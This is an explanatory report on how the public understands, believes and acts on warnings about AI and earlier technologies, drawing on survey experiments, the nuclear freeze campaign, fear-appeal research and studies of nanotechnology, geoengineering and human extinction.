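# How the public hears and misreads warnings about AI and other new technologies

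## How can we tell whether a warning has been understood, believed or misread?

Researchers, AI companies and campaign groups have warned the public about artificial intelligence (AI) for years, but their warnings became regular news only in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. Some warnings are about harms people already face, such as lost jobs or chatbots that hurt children. Others are about existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. These usually involve superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, and loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. Those who issue the warnings address voters, lawmakers, foreign governments and each other, often in the same text, and most want rules, a slowdown or an international agreement.

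The best-known appeals are these:

- March 2023: the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months.
- May 2023: the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that set the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of several leading AI companies signed it.
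- September 2025: Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone.
- October 2025: a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it.
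- June 4, 2026: Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI ...", in words quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The company added that if one firm stopped alone its rivals would race ahead, according to The Jakarta Post's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026).
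- November 30, 2026: Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want laboratories to agree on the limits and to have safeguards ready before each step up, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported.

These demands differ a good deal. A voter who has heard only that "experts want a pause" might be thinking of a six-month stop by companies, a ban with conditions attached, or an option that nobody has yet used. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) judge in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that the May 2023 statement won the most public and media attention of the early appeals. Attention is easy to count in headlines or internet searches, but it is much harder to find out what people took the statement to mean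 and whether it changed what they thought or did.

### Five outcomes

People who say that a warning "worked" may have any of five outcomes in mind.

| Outcome | What changes in the listener | How a researcher might measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Can restate what the sender claims and asks for | "Under this proposal, would one country stop, or several together?" |
| Belief | Thinks the claim true, or more likely than before | "How likely is it that people will lose control of advanced AI?" |
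| Policy support | Favours a particular measure | "Do you favour or oppose a treaty that limits advanced AI?" |
| Salience | Ranks AI higher among the problems that matter | "Which three problems facing the country matter most to you?" |
| Action | Signs, calls, donates, turns up | Counts of signatures, calls or people at a protest |

A message can change one of these responses without changing the others. *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010) describes an older experiment in which researchers gave some Illinois residents accurate facts about welfare programmes. Many residents had held badly wrong beliefs on the subject, but the facts did not change their opinions about welfare policy. The same researchers did change opinions with a blunter version, in which they asked students to guess the share of the national budget that goes to welfare and then immediately told them the true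 figure.

People can also support a policy without holding the belief that campaigners expect to produce that support. Participants backed six AI safety measures whether or not they worried about future catastrophes, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). People can also be concerned about a risk without making it a political priority. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which about 60% of people say they are concerned about loss of control, but people who have to rank society's problems put AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

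Some of the best figures on the step from opinion to action come from public health. *Using survey experiment pretesting to support future pandemic response* (Tappin and Hewitt, 2024) draws on an analysis of 376 campaigns that promoted COVID-19 vaccines on Facebook and Instagram. The campaigns spent about $3.41 for each person whose attitudes or beliefs they changed and $5.68 for each additional vaccination, or about three vaccinations for every five people whose minds they changed. That is a good rate, and political campaigns probably do worse, since getting vaccinated is a single, familiar errand and most people have no equally obvious thing to do about AI.

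### Three ways to fail

Suppose a campaign asks for an international pause, in which several countries agree to halt the most advanced AI development and compliance can be checked. Afterwards, support for a pause is no higher than before. The message may have had no effect because people skimmed it and forgot it. It may have backfired, making some people less supportive. Or people may have understood the proposal, thought about it, and decided that governments would cheat.

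Misreading can cause either of the first two results. A reader who thinks the proposal asks their own country to stop alone may well oppose it, and will give the same survey answer as a reader who understood the plan but expects cheating. The campaign needs to know which kind of reader it is addressing, because clearer wording may win over the first but won't persuade the second, who needs an argument about inspections.

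Research on political facts often finds that people hear a message correctly and still disagree with it. *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (Nyhan, 2021) reviews studies in which people accepted new information and then fitted it to their existing views, for instance by changing whom they blamed or by doubting the source. Sometimes their factual beliefs became more accurate but their opinions did not change.

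The obvious way to check is to ask people what they think the message said. However, *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success*, an experimental study of how speakers distort their opponents' arguments, notes that such questions can change how participants process a text or reveal what the researchers hope to find. The researchers therefore tried out their texts on a separate group of 81 people first. Message testers could similarly ask one group to explain a warning's proposal in their own words and a different group to give their opinion of it.

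### Polls, repeated surveys and experiments

A poll asks a sample of people the same questions at one time. With a decent sample, it gives a fair picture of belief, policy support or salience in a population, and of understanding if it includes questions about that. It can't show that a particular message caused the result, because people who have heard a warning differ in many other ways from people who have not. Repeated polls can show whether a change lasts. Nyhan gives the example of Barack Obama's birth certificate. After Obama released the full document in April 2011, more Americans believed he was born in the United States, but by 2012 belief had fallen back to its earlier level.

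In a before-and-after survey, researchers ask a question, show a message and ask again. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, by the research group AI Impacts, used this design to test eleven arguments, with about 45 people for each. Answers can also change for reasons other than the message. People forget the number they gave a minute ago, have second thoughts or work out what the researcher wants. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment*, a replication study, mentions research on memory in which virtually all the participants guessed the aim. Asking beforehand can also hide real change, because people tend to stick to their first answer. Nyhan and Reifler chose not to do it for this reason.

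A survey experiment deals with most of this by chance assignment. A computer randomly decides which respondents read the message and which read nothing, or read something unrelated. With enough people the groups start out alike on average, so a later difference between them comes from the text. The quantity of interest is the average treatment effect:

ATE = (1/N) × Σ [Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)]

Here N is the number of people, and the sum runs over all of them. Yᵢ(1) is the answer person i would give after reading the message, and Yᵢ(0) is the answer they would give without it. Since nobody can both read and not read the message, researchers estimate the effect by taking the average answer in the group that read it and subtracting the average in the group that didn't. If 54% of readers and 51% of non-readers favour a treaty, the estimate is three percentage points.

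A warning that raises support by four points in half the audience and lowers it by four in the other half has an average treatment effect of zero. Survey results may also differ from a warning's effect in a real campaign, because respondents are paid to read the message and usually answer at once, without hearing an opponent's reply. Tappin and Hewitt looked for studies that had tested the same messages in both settings and found only a handful. If the two sets of effects were uncorrelated, a campaign "might as well select a message at random". Their best guess for the correlation is 0.5, but they consider anything from 0.2 to 0.8 plausible.

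### Why 45 people per message is too few

Even a perfectly designed study needs enough participants to detect the effects in question, which are small. Tappin and Hewitt estimate that messages promoting COVID-19 vaccines had an average effect of about 0.10 standard deviations, or five percentage points on a yes-or-no question that splits the public evenly. They estimate the typical spread between messages at two-fifths of the average effect, or two points. Researchers comparing two warnings are therefore often looking for a difference of a point or two.

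If a survey compares 45 people who read a warning with 45 who do not, on a question where support normally stands at 50%, the standard error (the typical distance between a sample's result and the truth) is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 45), or 7.5 points, for each group. The standard error for the difference between the groups is √2 times as large, about 10.5 points, which gives a 95% margin of error of roughly plus or minus 21 points. If the warning really raises support by two points, the survey will still show a fall about four times in ten. It will give a statistically significant result about 5% of the time, the same rate as if the warning had no effect. Researchers would need about 9,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point rise, and about 39,000 in each group for a one-point rise.

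Asking the same people before and after a warning helps because each person serves as their own comparison, but chance can still make one message look better than the others. Suppose people estimate a risk from 0 to 100%, and their answers typically shift by 15 points between the two surveys (an invented but plausible figure). With 45 people, the margin of error on the average change is 4.4 points. If eleven equally ineffective messages were each tested this way, the best would appear to beat the average by about three and a half points by luck alone, and a campaign that trusted the result would spend its budget on a message no better than the rest.

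### The message people pick and the message that persuades

Large experiments are expensive, so campaigns often ask people to judge the messages instead. The most systematic way to do this is maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, in which respondents see several different sets of messages and pick the most and least compelling in each. Trippenbach and colleagues gave each respondent 15 sets of four, drawn from 18 messages. Because respondents have to choose, they can't give every message high marks, as they tend to do on rating scales. The simplest score for a message is the number of times people pick it as most compelling minus the number of times they pick it as least compelling.

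In an invented case, a campaign wants a law that requires outside safety tests for AI, and 100 people each choose among four messages. The campaign then runs a survey experiment on other people, with groups so large that chance hardly affects the results.

| Message | Most compelling | Least compelling | MaxDiff score | Support for the law after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals use AI for scams | 45 | 10 | +35 | 60% |
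| AI firms collect private data | 30 | 15 | +15 | 61% |
| Data centres raise power bills | 15 | 30 | −15 | 62% |
| AI firms grade their own safety tests | 10 | 45 | −35 | 65% |
| (no message) | | | | 60% |

The scam message easily ranks first but persuades nobody. People chose it because it said what they already thought, and that belief had long since had whatever effect it could on their view of the law. The message about safety tests is dull, but it told them something new that bears on the law. MaxDiff scores also always add up to zero, so one message would rank first even if all four were worthless, and the ranking doesn't show whether the winner is better than no message at all.

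A dial test has a similar limit. Members of a focus group turn a dial up or down as they listen to a speech or a script, so researchers can find the exact phrase at which people warm to it or lose interest. The group discussion afterwards is probably the best of all these instruments for catching a misreading, because people say in their own words what they took the speaker to mean. But with only a few dozen participants and no comparison group, researchers can't tell how common the misreading is or whether anyone's views changed.

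People's judgements of which message is more persuasive do not reliably predict which one works better. In a 2018 review, the persuasion researcher O'Keefe collected 151 comparisons between pairs of messages for which researchers had measured both how persuasive people thought each message was and how far it changed attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The message people judged more persuasive was also the more effective one in 58% of cases, which did not differ significantly from chance. Similarly, in *Predictive validity of evidence-based persuasion principles*, copy testing, in which advertisers try out an advertisement on consumers, identified the better of two advertisements 59% of the time, and experts did so 55% of the time. "Better" there meant only that people remembered the advertisement the next day.

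Some evidence seems to point the other way. In *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007) combined 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people judged a message to be and their attitude afterwards. They took this as support for using such judgements to plan campaigns. But the correlation compares people, while a campaign needs to compare messages. If an audience of worriers and sceptics reads two warnings, the worriers may rate both highly and finish with strong attitudes, while the sceptics do neither. That would produce a sizeable correlation even if the warning with the slightly lower ratings changed everyone's attitude more. O'Keefe's count compares messages, so it is more relevant, though its 58 percent may still reflect a small real advantage over guessing. Ranking drafts by perceived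 effectiveness seems a reasonable way to cut eighteen down to five, but a poor basis for saying that the top one changes minds.

### The backfire effect

Campaigners sometimes fear that a message will backfire. The idea that facts can drive people deeper into error became famous largely through experiments that Nyhan and Reifler ran in 2005 and 2006 with students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest. Each student read a mock news article in which a politician made a misleading claim. Some students, chosen at random, read a version that also corrected the claim.

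In the first experiment, the article quoted President George W. Bush on the danger that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists, and the correction reported that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion. Among conservatives, 32% of those who did not see the correction agreed that Iraq had possessed such weapons, compared with 64% of those who did. Among everyone else, agreement fell from 22% to 13% with the correction. Agreement among conservatives also rose, from 36% to 67%, when a correction disputed the claim that Bush's tax cuts had increased government revenue.

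Nyhan and Reifler's other results were much less dramatic. When they repeated the Iraq test a few months later with simpler wording, the correction worked on conservatives. A correction about stem cell research persuaded conservatives and moderates but did not move liberals in either direction. A further experiment, on a claim in a Michael Moore film, found no notable effect. The first Iraq result came from only 33 conservatives. By the arithmetic used above, a comparison that small has a margin of error of about 32 points either way, which is the size of the jump itself.

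Other researchers then looked for the backfire effect on a far larger scale, in five experiments with more than 10,100 people and corrections on 52 issues. They deliberately chose polarised issues on which backfire should appear, but no correction produced it. Nyhan treats this replication as the most notable evidence that backfire effects are "extremely rare in practice", and complains that journalists had treated two results out of five as a general rule. Swire, Berinsky and colleagues (2017), in *Processing political misinformation*, found no backfire in two more experiments. Poor measurement may explain some of the earlier findings. *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, which failed to reproduce backfire from corrections of vaccine myths, notes that single survey questions are often unreliable and that researchers have linked them to apparent backfire.

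A campaigner who sees no change after a message should first suspect that it did nothing or that its effect has already faded, before suspecting that it backfired. Nyhan finds that corrections usually make people's beliefs slightly more accurate, but that the gain then fades or is undone by a steady supply of contrary claims from politicians and media they trust. This evidence concerns corrections of political falsehoods, which differ from warnings about future dangers, so whether such warnings backfire needs to be tested separately.

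Surveys would miss one way a warning can backfire. A warning can persuade most of its readers and still lead an industry to organise against regulation, or convince a government that the technology is too powerful to leave to a rival. These reactions occur over months or years among people outside the survey sample, so the evidence for them comes from the history of real campaigns.

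## How were earlier warnings about new technologies received?

The closest precedent for today's calls for an international pause in AI is the nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s. American campaigners asked the United States and the Soviet Union to simultaneously stop adding to their nuclear arsenals. *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’* (Overpeck, 2012) recounts that by 1982 polls showed as many as eight in ten Americans in favour, and that in June of that year hundreds of thousands of people marched for the cause in New York. However, just as many people suspected that the Soviet Union would break such an agreement as supported it.

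The psychologist Fiske (1986) reviewed more than 50 surveys and experiments in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*. She found that 77% of Americans favoured a mutual nuclear freeze, with little difference by sex, age, income or education, but that the typical person did not support a freeze by the United States alone. People could evidently tell the two proposals apart, at least when a pollster spelled them out.

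People who supported a nuclear freeze rarely acted on that support. Fiske wrote that "most people do nothing," meaning that they did not sign petitions, write to their representatives or give money. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution in May 1983, but the United States and the Soviet Union never agreed to one.

### *The Day After*

On November 20, 1983, ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas City and the nearby town of Lawrence. About 100 million people watched it. Nuclear freeze groups had obtained advance copies and organised viewing parties and vigils, hoping the film would bring them recruits. Conservative commentators feared it would have a similar effect, and the publisher of *National Review* predicted "ignorant public hysteria".

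Both sides were wrong about the film's effects. In the studies that Fiske reviewed, people thought more about nuclear war after the broadcast and became gloomier about their chances of surviving one, but the extra attention faded after several weeks. People who did not watch also thought more about nuclear war, so the publicity probably had more effect than the film itself. The film did not make nuclear war seem closer, either. Powell, in a master's thesis on the period, notes that public expectations of a nuclear war had peaked in 1982 and were already falling.

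The fright wore off even faster. Daniel, Wolff and Smith (1987), in *War of the Worlds Revisited*, gave 37 viewers of *The Day After* a standard anxiety questionnaire. Their average score rose from 41 before the film to 55 just after it. Three days later, the 19 people who answered again were back to normal, though the other 18 had dropped out and may have felt differently. In an earlier experiment, men's anxiety rose by 14 points after they watched a film about accidents in a woodworking shop, compared with 11 points for the men who watched *The Day After*.

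More than a dozen reports examined whether people's views on nuclear policy changed, from minutes to months after the broadcast. According to Fiske, none found any change. Support for a mutual freeze was already so high that it had little room to grow. The film also took no position on policy and gave viewers no reason to think that political action would help. It is therefore better evidence of how people respond to a vivid picture of catastrophe than of how they respond to the freeze campaign's own message.

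One change did surprise researchers. For *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) telephoned random national samples on the evening of the broadcast, some before the film and some after it. They found that the film had helped President Reagan, whose arms build-up the freeze campaigners opposed, and they describe this as people rallying round the flag. The administration encouraged this response. Straight after the film, Secretary of State George Shultz told ABC that nuclear war was unacceptable and that the United States kept nuclear weapons only to make sure that nobody used them. A viewer who accepts that nuclear war would be horrible can conclude that the country needs fewer weapons, or that it needs enough of them to deter an attack. Someone who accepts a warning about superintelligence can similarly conclude that everyone should be stopped from building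 it, or that their own country should build it first.

The film may also have made people less confident that their own actions would make a difference. For *Fallout From The Day After* (1989), Schofield and Pavelchak surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. Respondents became more inclined to take part in antinuclear activities but less confident that doing so would help, though Fiske's review reports no effect on that confidence. Some people did ring antinuclear groups, mostly to ask for information.

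Surveys can't show how the film affected Reagan. He watched it at Camp David a month before the public did and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". In *The Day After*, the historian Craig (2023) argues that the events of that autumn, including the film, led to a "stark reversal" in Reagan's rhetoric and policy. Overpeck sees no immediate effect on foreign policy, since Reagan went on placing new missiles in Europe and pressed for faster research on missile defence. The Soviets also shot down a Korean airliner that autumn, and their military nearly mistook a NATO exercise for an attack, so it is hard to say how much the film contributed to any later change. A warning that doesn't change the policy views of 100 million people could still matter a great deal if it changes the president's.

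### The precedent of 1945

Trippenbach and colleagues, who advise AI campaigners against leading with extinction, count the 1983 film *The Day After* as a success but doubt that a warning about AI could repeat it. They point out that atomic bombs had destroyed two cities in 1945 and that every schoolchild had seen the pictures. Millions of people also remembered the bombing of other cities in the Second World War. Viewers could therefore connect nuclear war with something that had happened to people like them, whereas nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

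That difference is real, but it probably explains less than they suggest. The film did not change public opinion on policy, so the precedent has no such success to explain. Researchers had also tested *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945*, a documentary about the bombings that set the precedent, in 1970. Fiske reports much the same results as in 1983: more anxiety, more attention to nuclear war and no change in policy preferences.

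Knowing about Hiroshima did not give most Americans a concrete idea of nuclear war. When interviewers asked what came to mind, people mentioned "utter destruction" or "nobody left" and talked more about ruined buildings than about injured people. Survivors of Hiroshima, by contrast, talk almost entirely about human suffering.

The atomic bombings of 1945 may have shaped public opinion long before the later campaigns began. Fiske notes that support for mutual limits had held steady since 1945, as one would expect if the bombings had persuaded people. AI campaigners can't count on a similar consensus about loss of control, so they have to argue that the danger exists before they argue about what to do.

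### Fear and a remedy that works

Research on fear appeals suggests one reason why so much alarm about nuclear war led to so little action. A fear appeal is a message that stresses the harm awaiting people who don't follow its advice. *Appealing to Fear*, a meta-analysis by Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), pooled the results of earlier studies covering 248 samples and 27,372 people. On average, fear appeals moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations in the recommended direction, or about 14 percentage points on an evenly split question. The paper found no support for the old idea that very frightening messages work less well than moderately frightening ones.

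Fear appeals were more effective when they came with an assurance that the recommended action works or that the listener can carry it out. Without such an assurance, they were weaker but did not backfire, contrary to some theorists' predictions.

Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, separated the assurance that an action works from the assurance that people are capable of it. They used 158 comparisons, most of them from the same pool of studies. The average effect was 0.35 standard deviations when the message said that the action works (for instance, that a vaccine is the best protection against tetanus) and 0.18 when it did not. Telling people that they were capable of the action made no clear difference, with an effect of 0.29 when the message included that assurance and 0.31 when it did not. These figures compare studies that may also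 differ in other ways, and only one experiment had varied the two assurances independently. The evidence for telling people that the action works is fairly good, but there is much weaker evidence that encouragement adds nothing.

A campaigner who wants to frighten people about AI should therefore offer them something to do that they believe will help. This is much harder than in public health, which supplied 80% of Bigsby and Albarracín's comparisons. A vaccination protects someone who fears tetanus whatever everyone else does, but someone who fears superintelligence can at most join others in pressing governments or companies to act. Eleven of the comparisons dealt with environmental or social problems, which resemble AI in this respect, and their average effect was only 0.06, or about three points.

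The evidence on behaviour is also thin. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the articles measured whether people got vaccinated, and in that one the fear appeal made no difference. Albarracín, who worked on both meta-analyses, pointed out in Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015) that most experiments compare a more frightening message with a less frightening one. She advised campaigners not to rely on fear alone, and thought that teaching people the skills they need would usually work better.

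The few Americans who campaigned against nuclear weapons fit this account. Fiske found that their opinions were only somewhat stronger than other people's, but that they thought about nuclear war often and believed citizens could prevent it. Survivalists, who built shelters and stored food, believed that nobody could prevent a nuclear war but that a prepared family could survive one. Both groups took the danger seriously and did what they thought would work. People who come to believe that AI is dangerous but unstoppable might similarly protect their own careers and savings rather than sign a petition.

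### Reminders of death

Terror management theory offers a different reason to avoid talk of extinction. It holds that people control their fear of death by believing in something larger than themselves, such as a religion or a nation, and feeling that they live up to its standards. A reminder of death makes that fear harder to control, so people defend their self-esteem and cling harder to the beliefs they already hold. They may also dismiss the message that upset them. Trippenbach and colleagues rely partly on this theory in their case against extinction messages.

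Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three predictions about fear appeals that mention death. Mentioning death should make an appeal more effective if the recommended behaviour raises people's self-esteem, less effective if it lowers their self-esteem, and more effective when researchers measure the result after a delay. Messages mentioned death in 89 of the 248 samples, and none of the predictions held. This result depends on the statistical assumptions, because an earlier analysis of the same samples, which assumed that every study measured one common effect, had supported all three predictions. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

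Other researchers still argue that frightening messages provoke defensive reactions and work only in rare cases. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* traces this dispute back decades. Experiments may also miss the reaction that matters most to a campaign, which is ignoring the message, because paid participants can't skip a message as newspaper readers can. Terror management theory would also fit the rally behind Reagan after *The Day After*, since frightened people might well cling to their country and its leader, but Shultz's appearance explains the rally equally well. On present evidence, the theory gives campaigners a reason to test messages about extinction but little reason to drop them.

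### Nanotechnology and cultural cognition

By 1983, the public had held opinions about nuclear weapons for decades. With nanotechnology, the manipulation of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, researchers could watch people form opinions almost from scratch. In a December 2006 survey of about 1,500 Americans, 53% had heard nothing at all about it and another 28% had heard just a little.

Some researchers expected the public to warm to nanotechnology as it learned more, because earlier polls had found that the few people who knew about it liked it. The same survey showed this pattern, with 81% of those familiar with nanotechnology thinking its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47% of everyone else. But *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008) points out that the people familiar with it were also less worried about mad cow disease,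 private guns and nuclear power. Reading about nanotechnology can hardly have caused that. These people probably liked technology and worried little about risk in general, and had looked into nanotechnology for that reason. Kahan said in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008) that the pollsters had been "confusing cause with effect".

Kahan and colleagues had a different theory, which they call cultural cognition. Most people lack the time and training to judge technical evidence about a risk, so they rely on their values. They find it more comfortable to believe that activities they admire are safe and that society would be better off without activities they despise. The theory sorts values along two lines. Individualists, who want people and markets left alone, tend to doubt environmental and technological dangers because admitting them would justify restrictions. Communitarians,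 who put the group first, see business as a symbol of selfishness and readily believe that it causes harm. Hierarchists, who respect established authority, hear such warnings as attacks on the people in charge, while egalitarians resent the inequality that industry creates and welcome the warnings. People who have never heard of a technology cannot yet connect it to their values. Once they learn about it, the theory predicts that their opinions will diverge, even if everyone reads the same text.

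To test this, Kahan and colleagues gave about 350 more people two short paragraphs about nanotechnology, in random order. One described possible benefits, such as better medicines and cheaper energy, and the other possible dangers, such as harm from breathing in tiny particles and invisible devices for spying on people. Everyone in the study then rated nanotechnology on a four-point scale, where a higher score means that the benefits outweigh the risks.

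| Group | Read neither paragraph | Read both | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 | +0.16 |
| Egalitarian individualists | 2.56 | 2.60 | +0.04 |
| Hierarchical communitarians | 2.63 | 2.47 | −0.16 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 | −0.16 |
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 | −0.01 |

*Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (Kahan et al., 2009) found that balanced paragraphs about nanotechnology had practically no effect on average opinion, although they moved opinion in both directions. Without the paragraphs, egalitarian communitarians were slightly more favourable to nanotechnology than hierarchical individualists, but the difference was too small to mean anything. With them, hierarchical individualists were more favourable by 0.24 points. The paper became a standard warning against assuming that balanced information brings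 people together.

The evidence is weaker than that reputation suggests. The gap between the two groups shifted by 0.32 points. If each of the four groups had about 90 readers, and answers typically varied by about one point, the margin of error on that shift is also about 0.3 points. Kahan and colleagues reported the shift as significant using one-tailed tests, which are easier to pass because they count only movement in the predicted direction. Hierarchical communitarians became more worried, although respect for authority should have made them less so, so individualism seems to explain most of the effect. The gap between white and black respondents widened by 0.39 points, more than the gap between any of the cultural groups did. Kahan and colleagues treat this as support for their theory because race and cultural values are related, but a critic could fairly reply that almost any division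 would then support it.

*Affect, Values, and Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, a companion paper by Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, found that people's gut reactions to nanotechnology explained more of the variation in their answers than anything else did, including their values. Other critics think the theory underestimates how much facts can change people's minds. The psychologist Sander van der Linden and colleagues argue that telling people how many climate scientists agree can change beliefs about climate change and, through those beliefs, support for policy. Kahan replies that campaigners have publicised this agreement for two decades without ending the dispute.

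Nanotechnology never became a major political dispute in the United States. Kahan and colleagues had said that it need not, and the outcome shows that a small division in an experiment can fail to grow into a wider one if no party or movement takes it up. Many politicians and companies have already taken sides on AI, and almost everyone has now heard something about it. Warnings about AI therefore reach people who already have opinions, so the experiment is a poor guide to how far those opinions will shift. It does give campaigners a reason to look at the results for different groups separately.

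### Geoengineering and the choice of remedy

If people doubt a danger because they dislike the proposed remedy, a different remedy should make them more willing to consider the evidence. Kahan and colleagues tested this idea with geoengineering, the deliberate altering of the planet's climate, for instance by reflecting sunlight back into space. Climate warnings usually come with calls to restrict industry, whereas geoengineering suggests human ingenuity, which individualists admire. The working paper *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment* describes cultural values as "cognitively prior to facts" in public disputes about risk.

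*Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization* (Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment with 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in England. Everyone received the same scientific information about climate change, but the accompanying material varied. Cultural groups disagreed less about whether the science was valid when they had learned that geoengineering might supplement cuts in emissions.

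Many climate campaigners had feared that if people heard engineers may be able to cool the planet, they might worry less about climate change and see less need to cut emissions, a problem known as moral hazard. Climate Access' *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment* reported that participants who learned about geoengineering became more concerned about climate risks. This was apparently not the first such result, as Andrew Lockley introduced the paper to a geoengineering mailing list as "another study finding negative moral hazard". The climate scientist Caldeira (2014) welcomed it in reply. However, greater concern does not necessarily mean more support for cutting emissions, since a person could easily become more worried about the climate while hoping that engineers will make the cuts unnecessary.

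In Skeptical Science's *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?*, the geologist Andy Skuce objected that the participants had read an unrealistic account of what geoengineering could do. The text may still have brought people closer together, but a campaign might have to mislead people to get the same effect, and the effect might disappear once opponents described the costs and dangers.

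For AI, the experiment suggests that some people may reject evidence of danger because they hear it alongside a demand for regulation or a ban. They might judge the same evidence more openly if it came with a proposal for research on controlling AI systems. This is worth testing, but researchers should also ask whether those people still see any need for a pause, because a campaign could win agreement about the danger by persuading its audience that engineers already have it under control.

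## What does a warning about extinction do to people's beliefs?

Most people already think human extinction would be bad. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 183 Americans about it for *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, and 78% called it bad. On seven-point scales, respondents felt strongly that humanity needs to prevent it (average 6.0) and leaned towards funding that work ahead of areas such as education and health care (average 5.4).

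Campaigners who warn about extinction usually mean more than a very large number of deaths, but most of their listeners miss this. A thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit separates the two meanings. In the version Schubert and colleagues used, people rank no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity and a catastrophe that kills everyone from best to worst, and nearly everyone puts them in that order. They then say which difference is greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dead or the one between 80% dead and everyone dead. If only deaths matter, the first difference is four times as large as the second. Parfit thought the second was greater, because the survivors of the 80% catastrophe could rebuild, while the death of everyone would also end any future humanity might have had.

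Schubert and colleagues put the question to 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States, and randomly varied the description. The table shows what share of those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order agreed with Parfit.

| Description | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| No further information | 23% | 19% |
| The catastrophe kills zebras, not people | 44% | 35% |
| The catastrophe leaves people unable to have children | 47% | 29% |
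| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Humanity, if it survives, has a utopian future | 77% | 67% |

People who work against existential risk see it very differently. Of 28 people who named it as their most important cause, 24 agreed with Parfit unprompted. They think of extinction as the loss of the generations who would never live, while most of the public thinks of the victims and so puts extinction in the same class as other enormous disasters. A few sentences about the long term closed a good part of this gap, which suggests that many people hadn't considered it. The utopian version closed more, but it described a world without war, crime or sadness, and the Americans in the first survey expected the future to be only about as good as the present.

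### Priorities

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked why societies don't do more about a danger that people take so seriously. Their five studies, which first circulated as *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, included 2,147 people in the United States and China. The median American participant put the chance of extinction this century, from any cause, at 5%, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15%. The median American said the chance would have to be 30% before prevention became society's very highest priority, and the median Chinese participant said 40%.

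People gave extinction a much lower priority when they had to weigh it against other issues. When 185 Americans considered extinction on its own, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". When another 251 ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Only transport and car crashes ranked lower. People's rankings of extinction varied more than they would have if everyone had ranked the issues at random, so a fair number must have put it near the top and more near the bottom.

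Coleman and colleagues then tried to change these priorities through reasoning. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, they first asked half the participants how likely the death of a city of one million people would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. Everyone then answered the same question about extinction. Those asked about the city first gave a much lower threshold for extinction, a median of 9.5% compared with 20% in the control group. But they gave extinction hardly any more priority over health care, education and other everyday issues than the control group did.

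In another experiment, half of the 568 participants took a 10 to 15 minute course in expected value, which means multiplying the probability of an event by how much is at stake. They practised on examples such as an unlikely volcanic eruption that could kill thousands, and most did the sums correctly. The course was meant to show them that a small chance of extinction can outweigh a likelier but smaller harm. It did not change their priorities, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%, compared with 12% for people who had not taken the course. Perhaps the training made them more careful with numbers, and they realised they did not really believe the chance was as high as 12%.

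Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be "relatively fixed", but the evidence supports a weaker claim. In the experiment about the city, priorities rose by 0.1 points on a seven-point scale, or 0.07 standard deviations. With 500 people in each group, the true effect could range from slightly negative to about 0.2 standard deviations, which easily includes Tappin and Hewitt's average of 0.10 for vaccine messages. The two control groups also answered very differently, averaging +0.54 in January 2023 and −0.68 that March on what appears to be the same scale, where positive numbers favour preventing extinction. In March, people had to estimate the chance of extinction before they set their priorities, which may account for some of the gap. Whatever the reason, such a large difference between two similar samples suggests that priorities aren't very fixed.

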